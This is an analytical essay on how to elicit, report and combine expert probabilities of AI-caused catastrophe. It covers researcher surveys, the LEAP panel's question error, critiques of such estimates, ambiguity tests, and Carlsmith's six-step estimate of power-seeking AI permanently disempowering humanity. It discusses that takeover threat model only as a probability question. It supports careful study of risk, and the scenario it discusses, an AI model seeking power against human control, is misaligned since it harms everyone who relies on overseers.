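AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading venues, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

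When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, their median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled by 2024 but the mean rose by only about an eighth, so the doubling doesn't show that researchers had become twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, so the median barely reached 10%.

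The question sets no date, so one person may be thinking of 2040 and another of 2400. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive. In another part of the survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. If a change of wording can shift a date by 56 years, answers about extinction could be just as sensitive to wording.

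The estimates also depend on who answers. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question before the talks began, and their median answer was about 50%.

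Agreement can also be misleading when estimates are not independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median was 10%, the same as the researchers' median in 2024, although the study compares the models with the 2023 survey, where the median was 5%. The models probably learned from text that discusses such estimates, so their answers may only repeat published figures and add little evidence.

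Other surveys measure support for policies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer a probability of catastrophe from that, since one researcher might want a slowdown at a 1% risk and another only at 30%.

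### What individuals say

Public statements are even harder to compare. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded by estimating the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because these estimates have different time frames and conditions, they could come from people with similar beliefs or from people who disagree profoundly.

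Details like these get lost when others repeat the figures. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to 2036, but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade". Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) criticises the number for sounding more scientific than it is. It quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes the estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030.

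Some experts give ranges. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10–25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It lists a single figure, 20%, for Yoshua Bengio, another leading computer scientist, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. The list does not show whether Hinton's range is a set of priors, a rounded best guess or a record of different answers on different days.

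The philosopher Toby Ord is unusual in explaining how to read his numbers. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimates a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 30% for AI. Quoting only "1 in 10" leaves out how imprecise the evidence is.

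### Disagreement between experts and doubt within one

The same list of point estimates, running from 1% to 25%, could come from experts who each have a precise probability or from experts who all have the same wide range and report different points in it.

For quantities, the panel can separate disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty, because experts give a median forecast and also the values they think the outcome has a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. For example, experts forecast the share of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040 that will come from drugs discovered with AI. The middle half of the experts gave medians from 10% to 50%. The range between a typical expert's own 25% and 75% values was almost as wide, from 10% to 43%.

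Murphy and colleagues combine such forecasts into one distribution and split its variance into two parts. If expert $i$'s forecast has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average of } \sigma_i^2 + \text{variance of the } \mu_i.$$

Across all the questions that let people express their uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts. Looking only at the spread of the experts' best guesses would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

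Applying this split to the chance of a catastrophe would be a mistake. Suppose one expert says 1% and another 19%, and count a catastrophe as 1 and no catastrophe as 0. The formula puts 91% of the variance within experts, even if both are completely sure of their numbers, because someone who gives an event a 19% chance is uncertain whether it will happen. The result would be the same if the second expert said 19% but would accept anything from 5% to 40%. Only in that case does the expert face ambiguity, and someone would have to ask for a range or offer the right bets to find that out.

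### A share of votes that became a probability

To turn the panel's two conditional forecasts into an overall one, a reader needs to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute instead asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The panel's 2025 report described the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

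Yarrow Bouchard criticised this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), using the example of a volcano. If a survey asks what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that the volcano has erupted by then, the share will be close to 0% or 100%, because everyone will know whether it has. Someone who thinks an eruption is 49% likely might therefore answer 0%, while someone who thinks it is 51% likely might answer 100%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

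The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through what a careful panelist should have done. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the institute penalises the squared error of the answer, as it did, the expert should report the average of these shares:

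$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% = 35\%.$$

If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best answer would be 20%, so one belief can lead to three different numbers. The error can also be large in the other direction. A panelist who answered 23% and had the same expectations about their colleagues would think rapid progress only about 5% likely.

Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation during a survey with three pages of scenarios to read. One superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about the probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the answers can't be converted into probabilities.

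By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that people may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so a question about progress can't be graded, whereas one about the panel's votes can. They also pointed out that the error did not affect the report's main findings. Both points are fair, but a grade is useful only if readers can tell what belief the answer expresses. titotal suggested asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be graded. In a later survey, the institute did ask for a probability, but still one about the panel's opinion, namely how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree that human-level AI exists.

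Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that load dishwashers, and that this could raise people's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.

### The case against using the numbers

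The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go much further. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may see no danger, so it owes them reasons they could accept, and a forecaster's number is not such a reason unless something supports it.

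Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of support for a probability estimate. The first is a base rate from past cases. An insurer's base rate for car accidents may vary by about 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar. For AI catastrophe, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

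The second is a theory from which the probability follows. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't address whether people could control such an AI.

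Forecasters are left with judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a chance of 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less, including a quarter who gave a figure close to zero. The forecasters' written reasons contained speculation that anyone might offer and hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers reflect how worried different groups are.

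Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions lends little support to an estimate of AI risk that the forecaster can't explain, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI and scores barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

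This overstates the difficulty because it assumes the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, roughly a hundred thousand are enough under the Brier score. A direct check needs even fewer. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a million, will almost certainly see none of them happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. This check can therefore identify people who exaggerate rare risks in general. Whether they also exaggerate the risk from AI is a separate question, to which the argument about elections still applies.

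Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They add that proper scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the mean of their estimates, which gives a forecaster with a range of estimates reason to report a number towards the top. For example, someone who gives equal weight to 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% would report about 3.4%, although the middle estimate is 0.1%. But if the person does weight the three estimates equally, 3.4% is their probability and not an exaggeration. It misleads only readers who take it for a typical estimate. The selection argument is stronger, although the tournament's superforecasters gave low figures despite this selection.

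They still think forecasts of AI's performance or economic effects can be useful, because these outcomes occur soon and often enough to show who is good at predicting them. Narayanan co-authored the panel's 2025 report, in which most questions are about such outcomes.

### Replies

One reply to objections against numerical estimates is that verbal ones would be worse. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, described a 1951 report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. The debate about AI has the same problem. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.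 Earlier lists put his estimate of the probability of doom at 46%. Readers can't tell whether the new phrase means a higher risk, a lower one, or the same risk sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by putting the chance of doom at 15% and calling this a techno-optimist's view. But the problem was her label, and it was easy to spot because she also gave a number, which nobody would have guessed from the label alone.

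Another reply, made in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is that policy needs some estimate, even a subjective one. A government that ignores all the numbers still has to decide whether to pay for safeguards. If it weighs expected costs and declines to buy the safeguard that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is acting as if the probability of that loss were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that the government only has to judge whether the probability is above or below 10%. But that is still a judgement about a probability, and, like the forecasters' numbers, it has no past cases or theory to support it.

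Whether the experts' disagreement affects the decision depends on the safeguard's price. This safeguard is worth buying at the concerned group's estimate of 20% but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. If it cost only 0.1, it would be worth buying at either estimate, because even at 0.12% the expected loss is 0.12. A reader of Hanania's article similarly argues that a 2% chance of extinction calls for much the same response as a 17% chance. So before ignoring estimates because they vary widely, it is worth checking which decisions the variation affects.

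A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, but a forecast usually includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Two readers raise this problem in comments, and neither side has solved it. One, responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, doubts that anyone can define a baseline without safety measures, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. The other, responding to Hanania, notes that some low forecasts probably assume strict regulation. If they do, it would be a mistake to use them to argue against regulation. Williams avoids the problem by stating the condition attached to the 70% figure, and the panel could do the same by asking for forecasts with and without a particular law.

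Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They therefore reject restrictions on AI development, which they also expect to increase the risk. Another reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high, and how anyone so sceptical about estimates can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

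The advice resembles the unanimity rule but adds a default for options the rule can't rank. If the probability range for a catastrophe runs from nearly zero to 30%, the rule can't settle whether to buy the safeguard that costs 10. Narayanan and Kapoor default to going without it, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. Someone who thinks the burden lies with those who build dangerous technology could accept the same range and buy the safeguard.

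## Applying the choice test to AI catastrophe

Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and critics doubt that the evidence supports any number. The Epstein–Zhang test suggests that each expert could report a point estimate for an event that passes the test and a range for one that fails.

This rule is an inference from Epstein and Zhang's theorem. They wrote about choices, not reports, and did not propose the rule themselves. The inference is natural because someone who satisfies their axioms has exactly one probability for each event that passes the test, and can report it as a point estimate. For an event that fails, no single probability accounts for the person's bets.

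### A questionnaire on AI incidents

The rule looks most useful for quantities that someone will measure soon. Suppose a public register counts serious AI incidents each year, and a researcher divides next year's possible totals into three bands: fewer than 200, 200 to 400, and more than 400. An expert thinks the counts from earlier years support a 60% chance of the lowest band. Those counts provide little evidence about how far the total might rise if it reaches 200, so the expert gives each of the other two bands a range of 10% to 30%. If asked for a single percentage for each band, the expert might answer 60%, 20% and 20%. A reader couldn't tell from those figures that the 60% is based on evidence and the even split of the remaining 40% is a guess.

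To test the top band, the researcher offers a choice between two bets and then changes what the top band pays. The researcher learns nothing from a straight choice between the two lower bands, because an expert who follows maxmin prefers the lowest band either way, by 60% to 10% when the top band pays nothing and by 70% to 40% when it pays the prize. The bets need to be closer in value, which the researcher can achieve with a wheel of 100 equal segments. One bet now wins if the total is under 200 and the pointer stops in the first 25 segments. The other wins if the total is 200 to 400.

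| Prize on "more than 400" | Under 200, and first 25 segments: worst case | 200 to 400: worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 10% |
| The full prize | 25% | 40% |

The preference reverses, so the top band fails the test. The middle band fails for the same reason, while the lowest band passes because every prior gives it 60%. Under the rule, the expert reports 60% for the lowest band and a range for each of the others. The test could help experts who feel so unsure about AI that they would rather give ranges for everything, since they can use their own bets to tell which estimates need a range.

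The bets would settle within about a year, so the researcher could pay out on one question chosen at random. The researcher would be wise to leave out experts who can affect the total, because someone at an AI company might influence how many incidents reach the register and so win their own bet.

No published study seems to have put this test to AI experts, whose surveys and panels have asked for forecasts and not for bets.

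### Catastrophe or no catastrophe

Questions about AI catastrophe usually concern one event that either happens or doesn't. With only those two states, every expert passes the choice test, for the same reason that red passes in the two-colour urn. An expert whose range runs from 0.01% to 60% passes, and so does one who is sure of 7%. Under the rule, both would report a single number. Adding a coin toss to the question is not enough to change this. Epstein and Zhang note that in their example with two urns, one with known odds, nothing counts as ambiguous under the test if each urn has only two outcomes.

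A longer list of states can help. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress in AI a 50% chance and thinks that a catastrophe could happen only after rapid progress, in which case its chance is 2% to 40%. Overall, the chance of a catastrophe is then 1% to 20%, and the chance of rapid progress without one is 30% to 49%. The researcher offers a bet on rapid progress without a catastrophe, which is worth 30% in the worst case. The alternative wins if progress is slow and the wheel stops in the first 70 segments, which is worth 35%, so the expert takes it. If both options also pay the prize after a catastrophe, their worst-case values become 50% for the bet and 36% for the alternative. The expert then switches to the bet, so catastrophe now fails the test.

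The expert's beliefs are the same in both versions, so whether they report a number or a range depends on how finely the researcher divided the possibilities. A longer list does not always work either, since Nehring's example shows that some ranges pass no matter how many states are listed. The longer list also requires the researcher to promise a prize if the catastrophe happens.

### Prizes after a catastrophe

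The test assumes that the better of two prizes is better in every state. Epstein and Zhang concede that when preferences depend on the state, they have "nothing to say about the meaning of ambiguity". An observer who applied the test to extinction anyway would still get a result, but it would be badly wrong.

Baccelli (2015) explains why in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, using a case Robert Aumann sketched in a letter to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. In one version, her death would leave him so devastated that no amount of money would matter to him. A prize he would receive only if she died is therefore worth nothing to him, so he always bets on her recovery. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, yet Savage's method puts the probability of her death at zero.

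An expert who expects that an AI catastrophe would kill them is in the same position. Changing the prize on extinction never reverses this expert's choices, because they don't care what they would win if humanity died out. They are also indifferent between any two bets on different ways for humanity to die out. Extinction therefore passes the test, and the theorem assigns it a probability of zero. Under the rule, the expert would report 0% whether they believe the probability is 1%, 30% or anything in between.

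Many surveys use a lower threshold, such as the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Most bettors would survive that, but money might be worth less to them afterwards. In another version of the case, Mr Smith would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much. His bets look like those of someone who thinks her recovery twice as likely as her death. An expert's bets on a catastrophe can be distorted in the same way, and the choices alone don't reveal the distortion. An expert who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance, and expects money to be half as useful after one, bets like someone who gives it 5.3%. If money would be twice as useful, because survivors badly need supplies, the expert bets like someone who gives it 18%.

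The choice of prize can matter just as much. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the "unique" probability in theories like Savage's depends on what the theorist counts as a constant outcome. Suppose a catastrophe would halve what a dollar buys, and the expert cares only about how much food they can get. If their bets for food parcels suggested a 10% probability of catastrophe, their bets for dollars would suggest 5.3%.

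Choices can reveal more about an expert's beliefs when the expert has a range rather than a precise probability. If a person maximises expected utility, halving the probability of a state and doubling the value of every prize in it leaves all their choices unchanged, so an observer can't separate belief from value. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that the same adjustment can change the choices of someone who follows maxmin. Such a person uses different priors for different bets, and one adjustment to the value of prizes can't compensate for changes in all of those priors at once. If there are only two states, two priors are enough to pin down the person's whole range. The result assumes that prizes have some value in every state, so it doesn't cover extinction.

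The choice test probably doesn't help much with lesser catastrophes either, because no ordinary bet would make the expert use more than one prior. Suppose the range is 1% to 30%, a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000 to the expert, and the prize is a gain of 1. The expert is far worse off in a catastrophe whichever way they bet, so the worst prior is always 30%. A bet on the catastrophe therefore adds 0.3 to the worst-case expected value, and a bet against it adds 0.7. These add up to 1, just as they would for someone who is sure that the probability is 30%. The flood forecaster's two matching probabilities added up to less than 100% only because the forecaster had nothing else to lose from a flood. Everyone has something to lose from an AI catastrophe, so a cautious expert with a wide range can bet exactly like someone with a single probability.

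### Prepaid bets and other workarounds

Someone who expects the world to end can still bet on it if the other side pays first. Caplan (2017) describes such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan, an economist who finds the worry fanciful, paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 2030. In Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, a second pessimist accepts $250 now and owes $500 in 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet for €10,000. The optimist puts the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year, while the pessimist thinks doom is about 90% likely once artificial general intelligence arrives.

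Such bets show that someone holds a view strongly, but they are a poor way to measure a probability. A pessimist who values $1 now as much as $1 in 2030 expects to gain from the 2017 bet only if they think the chance of doom is above 50%. If they value $1 now as much as $1.50 in 2030, the threshold falls to 25%, and if they value it as much as $2, they expect to gain at any probability above zero. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which the borrower need not repay if the world ends. The same is true of a mortgage, so a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank should do that instead. *You can't really bet on doom* likewise notes that someone certain of doom could empty their pension and remortgage their house.

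Prepayment can't provide everything the test needs either. A researcher could imitate a prize on extinction by paying the expert now and taking the money back if humanity survives. But half of the test swaps the event and its complement, and there the expert must choose which of two kinds of extinction to attach a prize to. Prepayment can't imitate that choice, because money paid in advance can't depend on which kind occurs.

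Another approach uses hypothetical questions. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) derive a person's probabilities by requiring their actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have if the probabilities were given. For example, a researcher might ask an expert to suppose that a catastrophe has a known chance of 10% and then offer imaginary bets. If the expert's answers show that they value a prize half as much after a catastrophe as they would without one, the researcher can correct the 5.3% from the real bets to 10%. But this relies on what the expert says about an imaginary situation, which a test based on choices was meant to avoid. It also can't help with extinction if no prize matters to the expert afterwards, because the real bets then reveal nothing about the expert's probability.

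Choices that change the risk might be more informative. Baccelli discusses work, going back to Jacques Drèze, that infers beliefs from the choices of people who can influence which state occurs. As a crude example for AI, suppose an expert would pay $100 to remove a known 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and $1,000 for a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. The expert then values the measure as much as a 1 in 1,000 reduction in their chance of dying, which implies a total extinction risk of 1%. This assumes that the expert regards extinction as no worse than their own death and agrees that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. A cautious expert with a range would pay according to its upper end, so the payment would not reveal how wide the range is.

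Researchers could also replace the catastrophe with a proxy that bettors are likely to survive, such as an AI incident that kills at least 50 people by 2030. The test works about as well for this as for the register of incidents. But suppose the expert's probability for the proxy passes the test at 40%, and the expert thinks that a catastrophe could only follow such an incident, with a chance of anywhere from 1% to 50% if one occurs. The chance of a catastrophe is then between 0.4% and 20%. The width of that range comes entirely from the expert's doubt about whether a catastrophe would follow the incident, and a bet on that can't be settled.

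### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Some analysts estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking it into steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

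| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | This claim and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
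| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The multiplication is correct if the expert has a precise probability at every step. But passing the test on separate claims does not guarantee this, because the events that pass need not include their intersections. Suppose an expert's bets give one claim a probability of 60% and another 30%. If the expert doesn't know how the claims are related, the chance that both are true could be anything from 0% to 30%, since

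$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; P(A \cap B) \;\le\; \min(p,q).$$

Two claims with probabilities of 60% and 30% have a joint probability of 0% if they can't both be true, 18% if they are independent, and 30% if the less likely one can't be true without the other. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes independence. If Carlsmith's six figures were separate probabilities for his six claims, they would allow any joint probability from 0% to 40%.

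Carlsmith avoids that mistake because his probabilities are conditional. But an expert who uses this method needs a probability for every entry in the last column, not just for each claim on its own. The test for a scenario model should therefore cover "the first claim", "the first two claims together" and so on. Asking about each claim separately would miss the expert's doubt about how the claims are connected.

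Even slight imprecision at each step can make the total much less precise. If every conditional probability could be ten points higher or lower, with the last capped at 100%, the total would range from 1.6% to 12.7%. Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the claims and got results from about 1% to about 40%.

Splitting the argument into different steps can also change the estimate. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so adding steps may lower the product. They also find it hard to predict how their view of a later claim would change if the earlier ones proved true. To check this, Carlsmith restated the argument as three claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak reassurance that the split doesn't matter, because he chose both sets of numbers and deliberately made them consistent.

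### Paths that nobody has listed

The test assumes a complete list of possible states. This is reasonable for an urn whose possible colours are known, but less so for AI catastrophe, because nobody can name all the ways AI might cause one.

Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound because systems without all the listed abilities might seek power, and people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these routes. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that don't involve AI seeking power, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people. On the other hand, Carlsmith thinks that pictures of the future as specific as this one generally turn out to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered.

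An expert can pass the test on every event in an incomplete list. Suppose the list contains three mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, and the expert's bets imply probabilities of 3%, 1% and 1%. The expert reports a total of 5%. A colleague then suggests adding "some route that nobody has described". If the expert gives this route a range of 0% to 10%, the total becomes 5% to 15%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about AI and the original bets were consistent.

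A long list of specific routes to catastrophe can reveal ambiguity about those routes but is likely to miss others. A catch-all entry makes the list complete, although the researcher can't divide that entry into separate routes for the expert to bet on. A single event called "AI catastrophe, by any route" also covers the unforeseen, but it brings back the two-state question, which can't reveal ambiguity because everyone passes it. A better model doesn't remove the difficulty because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology, no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong.

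### From a verdict to a width

When an event fails the choice test, the rule requires a range, but the test doesn't provide one. Even an expert whose range is as narrow as 6.9% to 7.1% fails the test, although they could safely report 7%.

The researcher could learn more than the verdict from the incident questionnaire by finding the number of wheel segments that makes the expert indifferent between the two bets. When the top band pays nothing, that number is about 17, because 17% of the lowest band's 60% is roughly the 10% that the middle band is worth. When the top band pays, it is 50, and half of 60% is 30%. These results, 10% and 30%, are the ends of the expert's range for the middle band, but they match the range only because this expert follows maxmin. With α-maxmin and α at 0.8, the same calculation would give 14% and 26%, so this method, like matching probabilities, doesn't separate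 the expert's caution from the imprecision of their estimate.

*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) describes a different test, which yields an interval even for a yes-or-no event. A person can bet on the event, bet against it, or mix the two bets. Suppose an expert with no other stake in the event has a range of 1% to 30% and follows maxmin. The bet on the event gives a 90% chance of the prize if it happens, and the bet against it gives a 10% chance if it doesn't. In the worst case, the expert's overall chance of winning is 0.9% with the first bet and 7% with the second. If the expert mixes them, using a lottery that assigns the first bet one time in ten and the second otherwise, the chance of winning is 9% whether or not the event happens, so the expert prefers to mix.

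If the researcher changes the chances from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the bet against the event is worth 28% at worst and the corresponding mixture is worth 24%, so the expert stops mixing. The expert mixes whenever the chance attached to the bet against the event is between 1% and 30%. Someone with a single probability never strictly prefers to mix. The paper cautions that, without further assumptions, a wide interval may come from a strong dislike of ambiguity as much as from imprecise beliefs. For an AI catastrophe, the method also needs prizes that would still be worth having if it happened, and an expert who would lose nothing else.

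With any of these methods, a researcher could mistake a change of mind for ambiguity. Carlsmith's central estimate varies between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations come to mind. Someone whose views shift this much might reverse a choice ten minutes later simply because their estimate had changed. The researcher would have to repeat the questions in a different order and see whether the reversals persist.

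### Bets, evidence and base rates

Even if someone solved all these problems, the test would still describe the expert and not the evidence. Anyone who maximises expected utility passes the test for every event, so an expert who has studied AI for 20 years and one who made up "7%" this morning both pass if they bet consistently with their numbers.

Howard Raiffa's change of mind about Ellsberg's urn shows that a person can go from failing the choice test to passing it without learning anything about the urn. Under the rule, he would have reported a range for blue before he corrected his choices and a point estimate afterwards. Forecasters who practise giving precise probabilities may likewise pass more often than AI researchers who don't. If they do, the rule would make the forecasters' estimates seem more authoritative only because the forecasters bet consistently.

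Epstein and Zhang's definition mentions only acts and how a person ranks them, not base rates. An expert can therefore pass without a base rate, by betting on an unprecedented event exactly as if it had a probability of 7%. An expert who has a base rate can still fail. An actuary with a century of flood records may doubt that the past is a good guide to a changing climate, and may bet on floods as most people bet on blue. So the lack of a base rate for AI catastrophe doesn't show that an expert's bets on it will fail the test, and an expert who passes still hasn't answered the complaint that there is no base rate.

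Saying when an expert *ought* to treat an event as ambiguous would require a norm that connects evidence to sets of priors. One possible norm is to keep every prior that the evidence doesn't rule out, and to treat an event as ambiguous if those priors assign it different probabilities. This norm is easy to apply to Ellsberg's urn, where people know the chance of drawing red but know only that there are between 0 and 60 blue balls.

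For AI, the difficulty is deciding what rules out a prior. If only a logical contradiction does, the range for AI catastrophe runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The range for next year's incident total is just as wide, because past counts can't make a sudden surge logically impossible. If a record of similar cases can also rule out priors, base rates become relevant and the range for incidents narrows. But then the norm must specify how similar the cases have to be, which people dispute for AI.

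With such a norm, a researcher could use the test to check whether experts bet as their evidence warrants. An expert who passes where the norm requires a range has settled on a number that the evidence doesn't single out. Elga, who wants a precise probability even when the evidence is thin, would reject the norm. Observing people's choices can't show who is right, since both someone with a precise probability and someone with a range can satisfy all of Epstein and Zhang's axioms.

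## Ways of writing down and combining uncertain estimates

The choice test doesn't settle how experts should report the chance of an AI catastrophe, so they have to choose a format based on the information it includes and leaves out. Besides a number or a range, one option is the more elaborate format that climate scientists, who also study processes that nobody fully understands, have used for years.

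### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses two scales. The first is likelihood, which *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines as follows.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
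| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Each term stands for a range, and some ranges contain others, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both likely and very likely. The second scale is confidence, which has five levels from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and the level of agreement. Confidence describes the weight of the evidence, which a bare probability such as "7%" leaves out. The guidance also does not let authors write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

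The authors may give an event a likelihood only if their confidence is high or very high. If they know only the direction or the order of magnitude of a change, they state their confidence where they can. If a variable is ambiguous, or they know little about the processes behind it, they give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Instead, they describe the evidence (for example, "limited") and the agreement (for example, "low"), and explain what the outcome depends on.

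AI catastrophe probably belongs in this last category, so an AI panel that followed the rules strictly would publish no probability. That would please critics of the numbers, but it would not help a government decide how much to pay for a safeguard. But the guidance also encourages authors to report on unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, in numbers where possible.

The IPCC's sea-level projections show how it handles this tension. In *Climate Change 2021*, Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021) project with medium confidence that if emissions are very high, the sea will likely rise 0.63 to 1.01 metres above its 1995–2014 level by 2100. They also say, with low confidence, that they can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because scientists don't understand ice sheets well enough.

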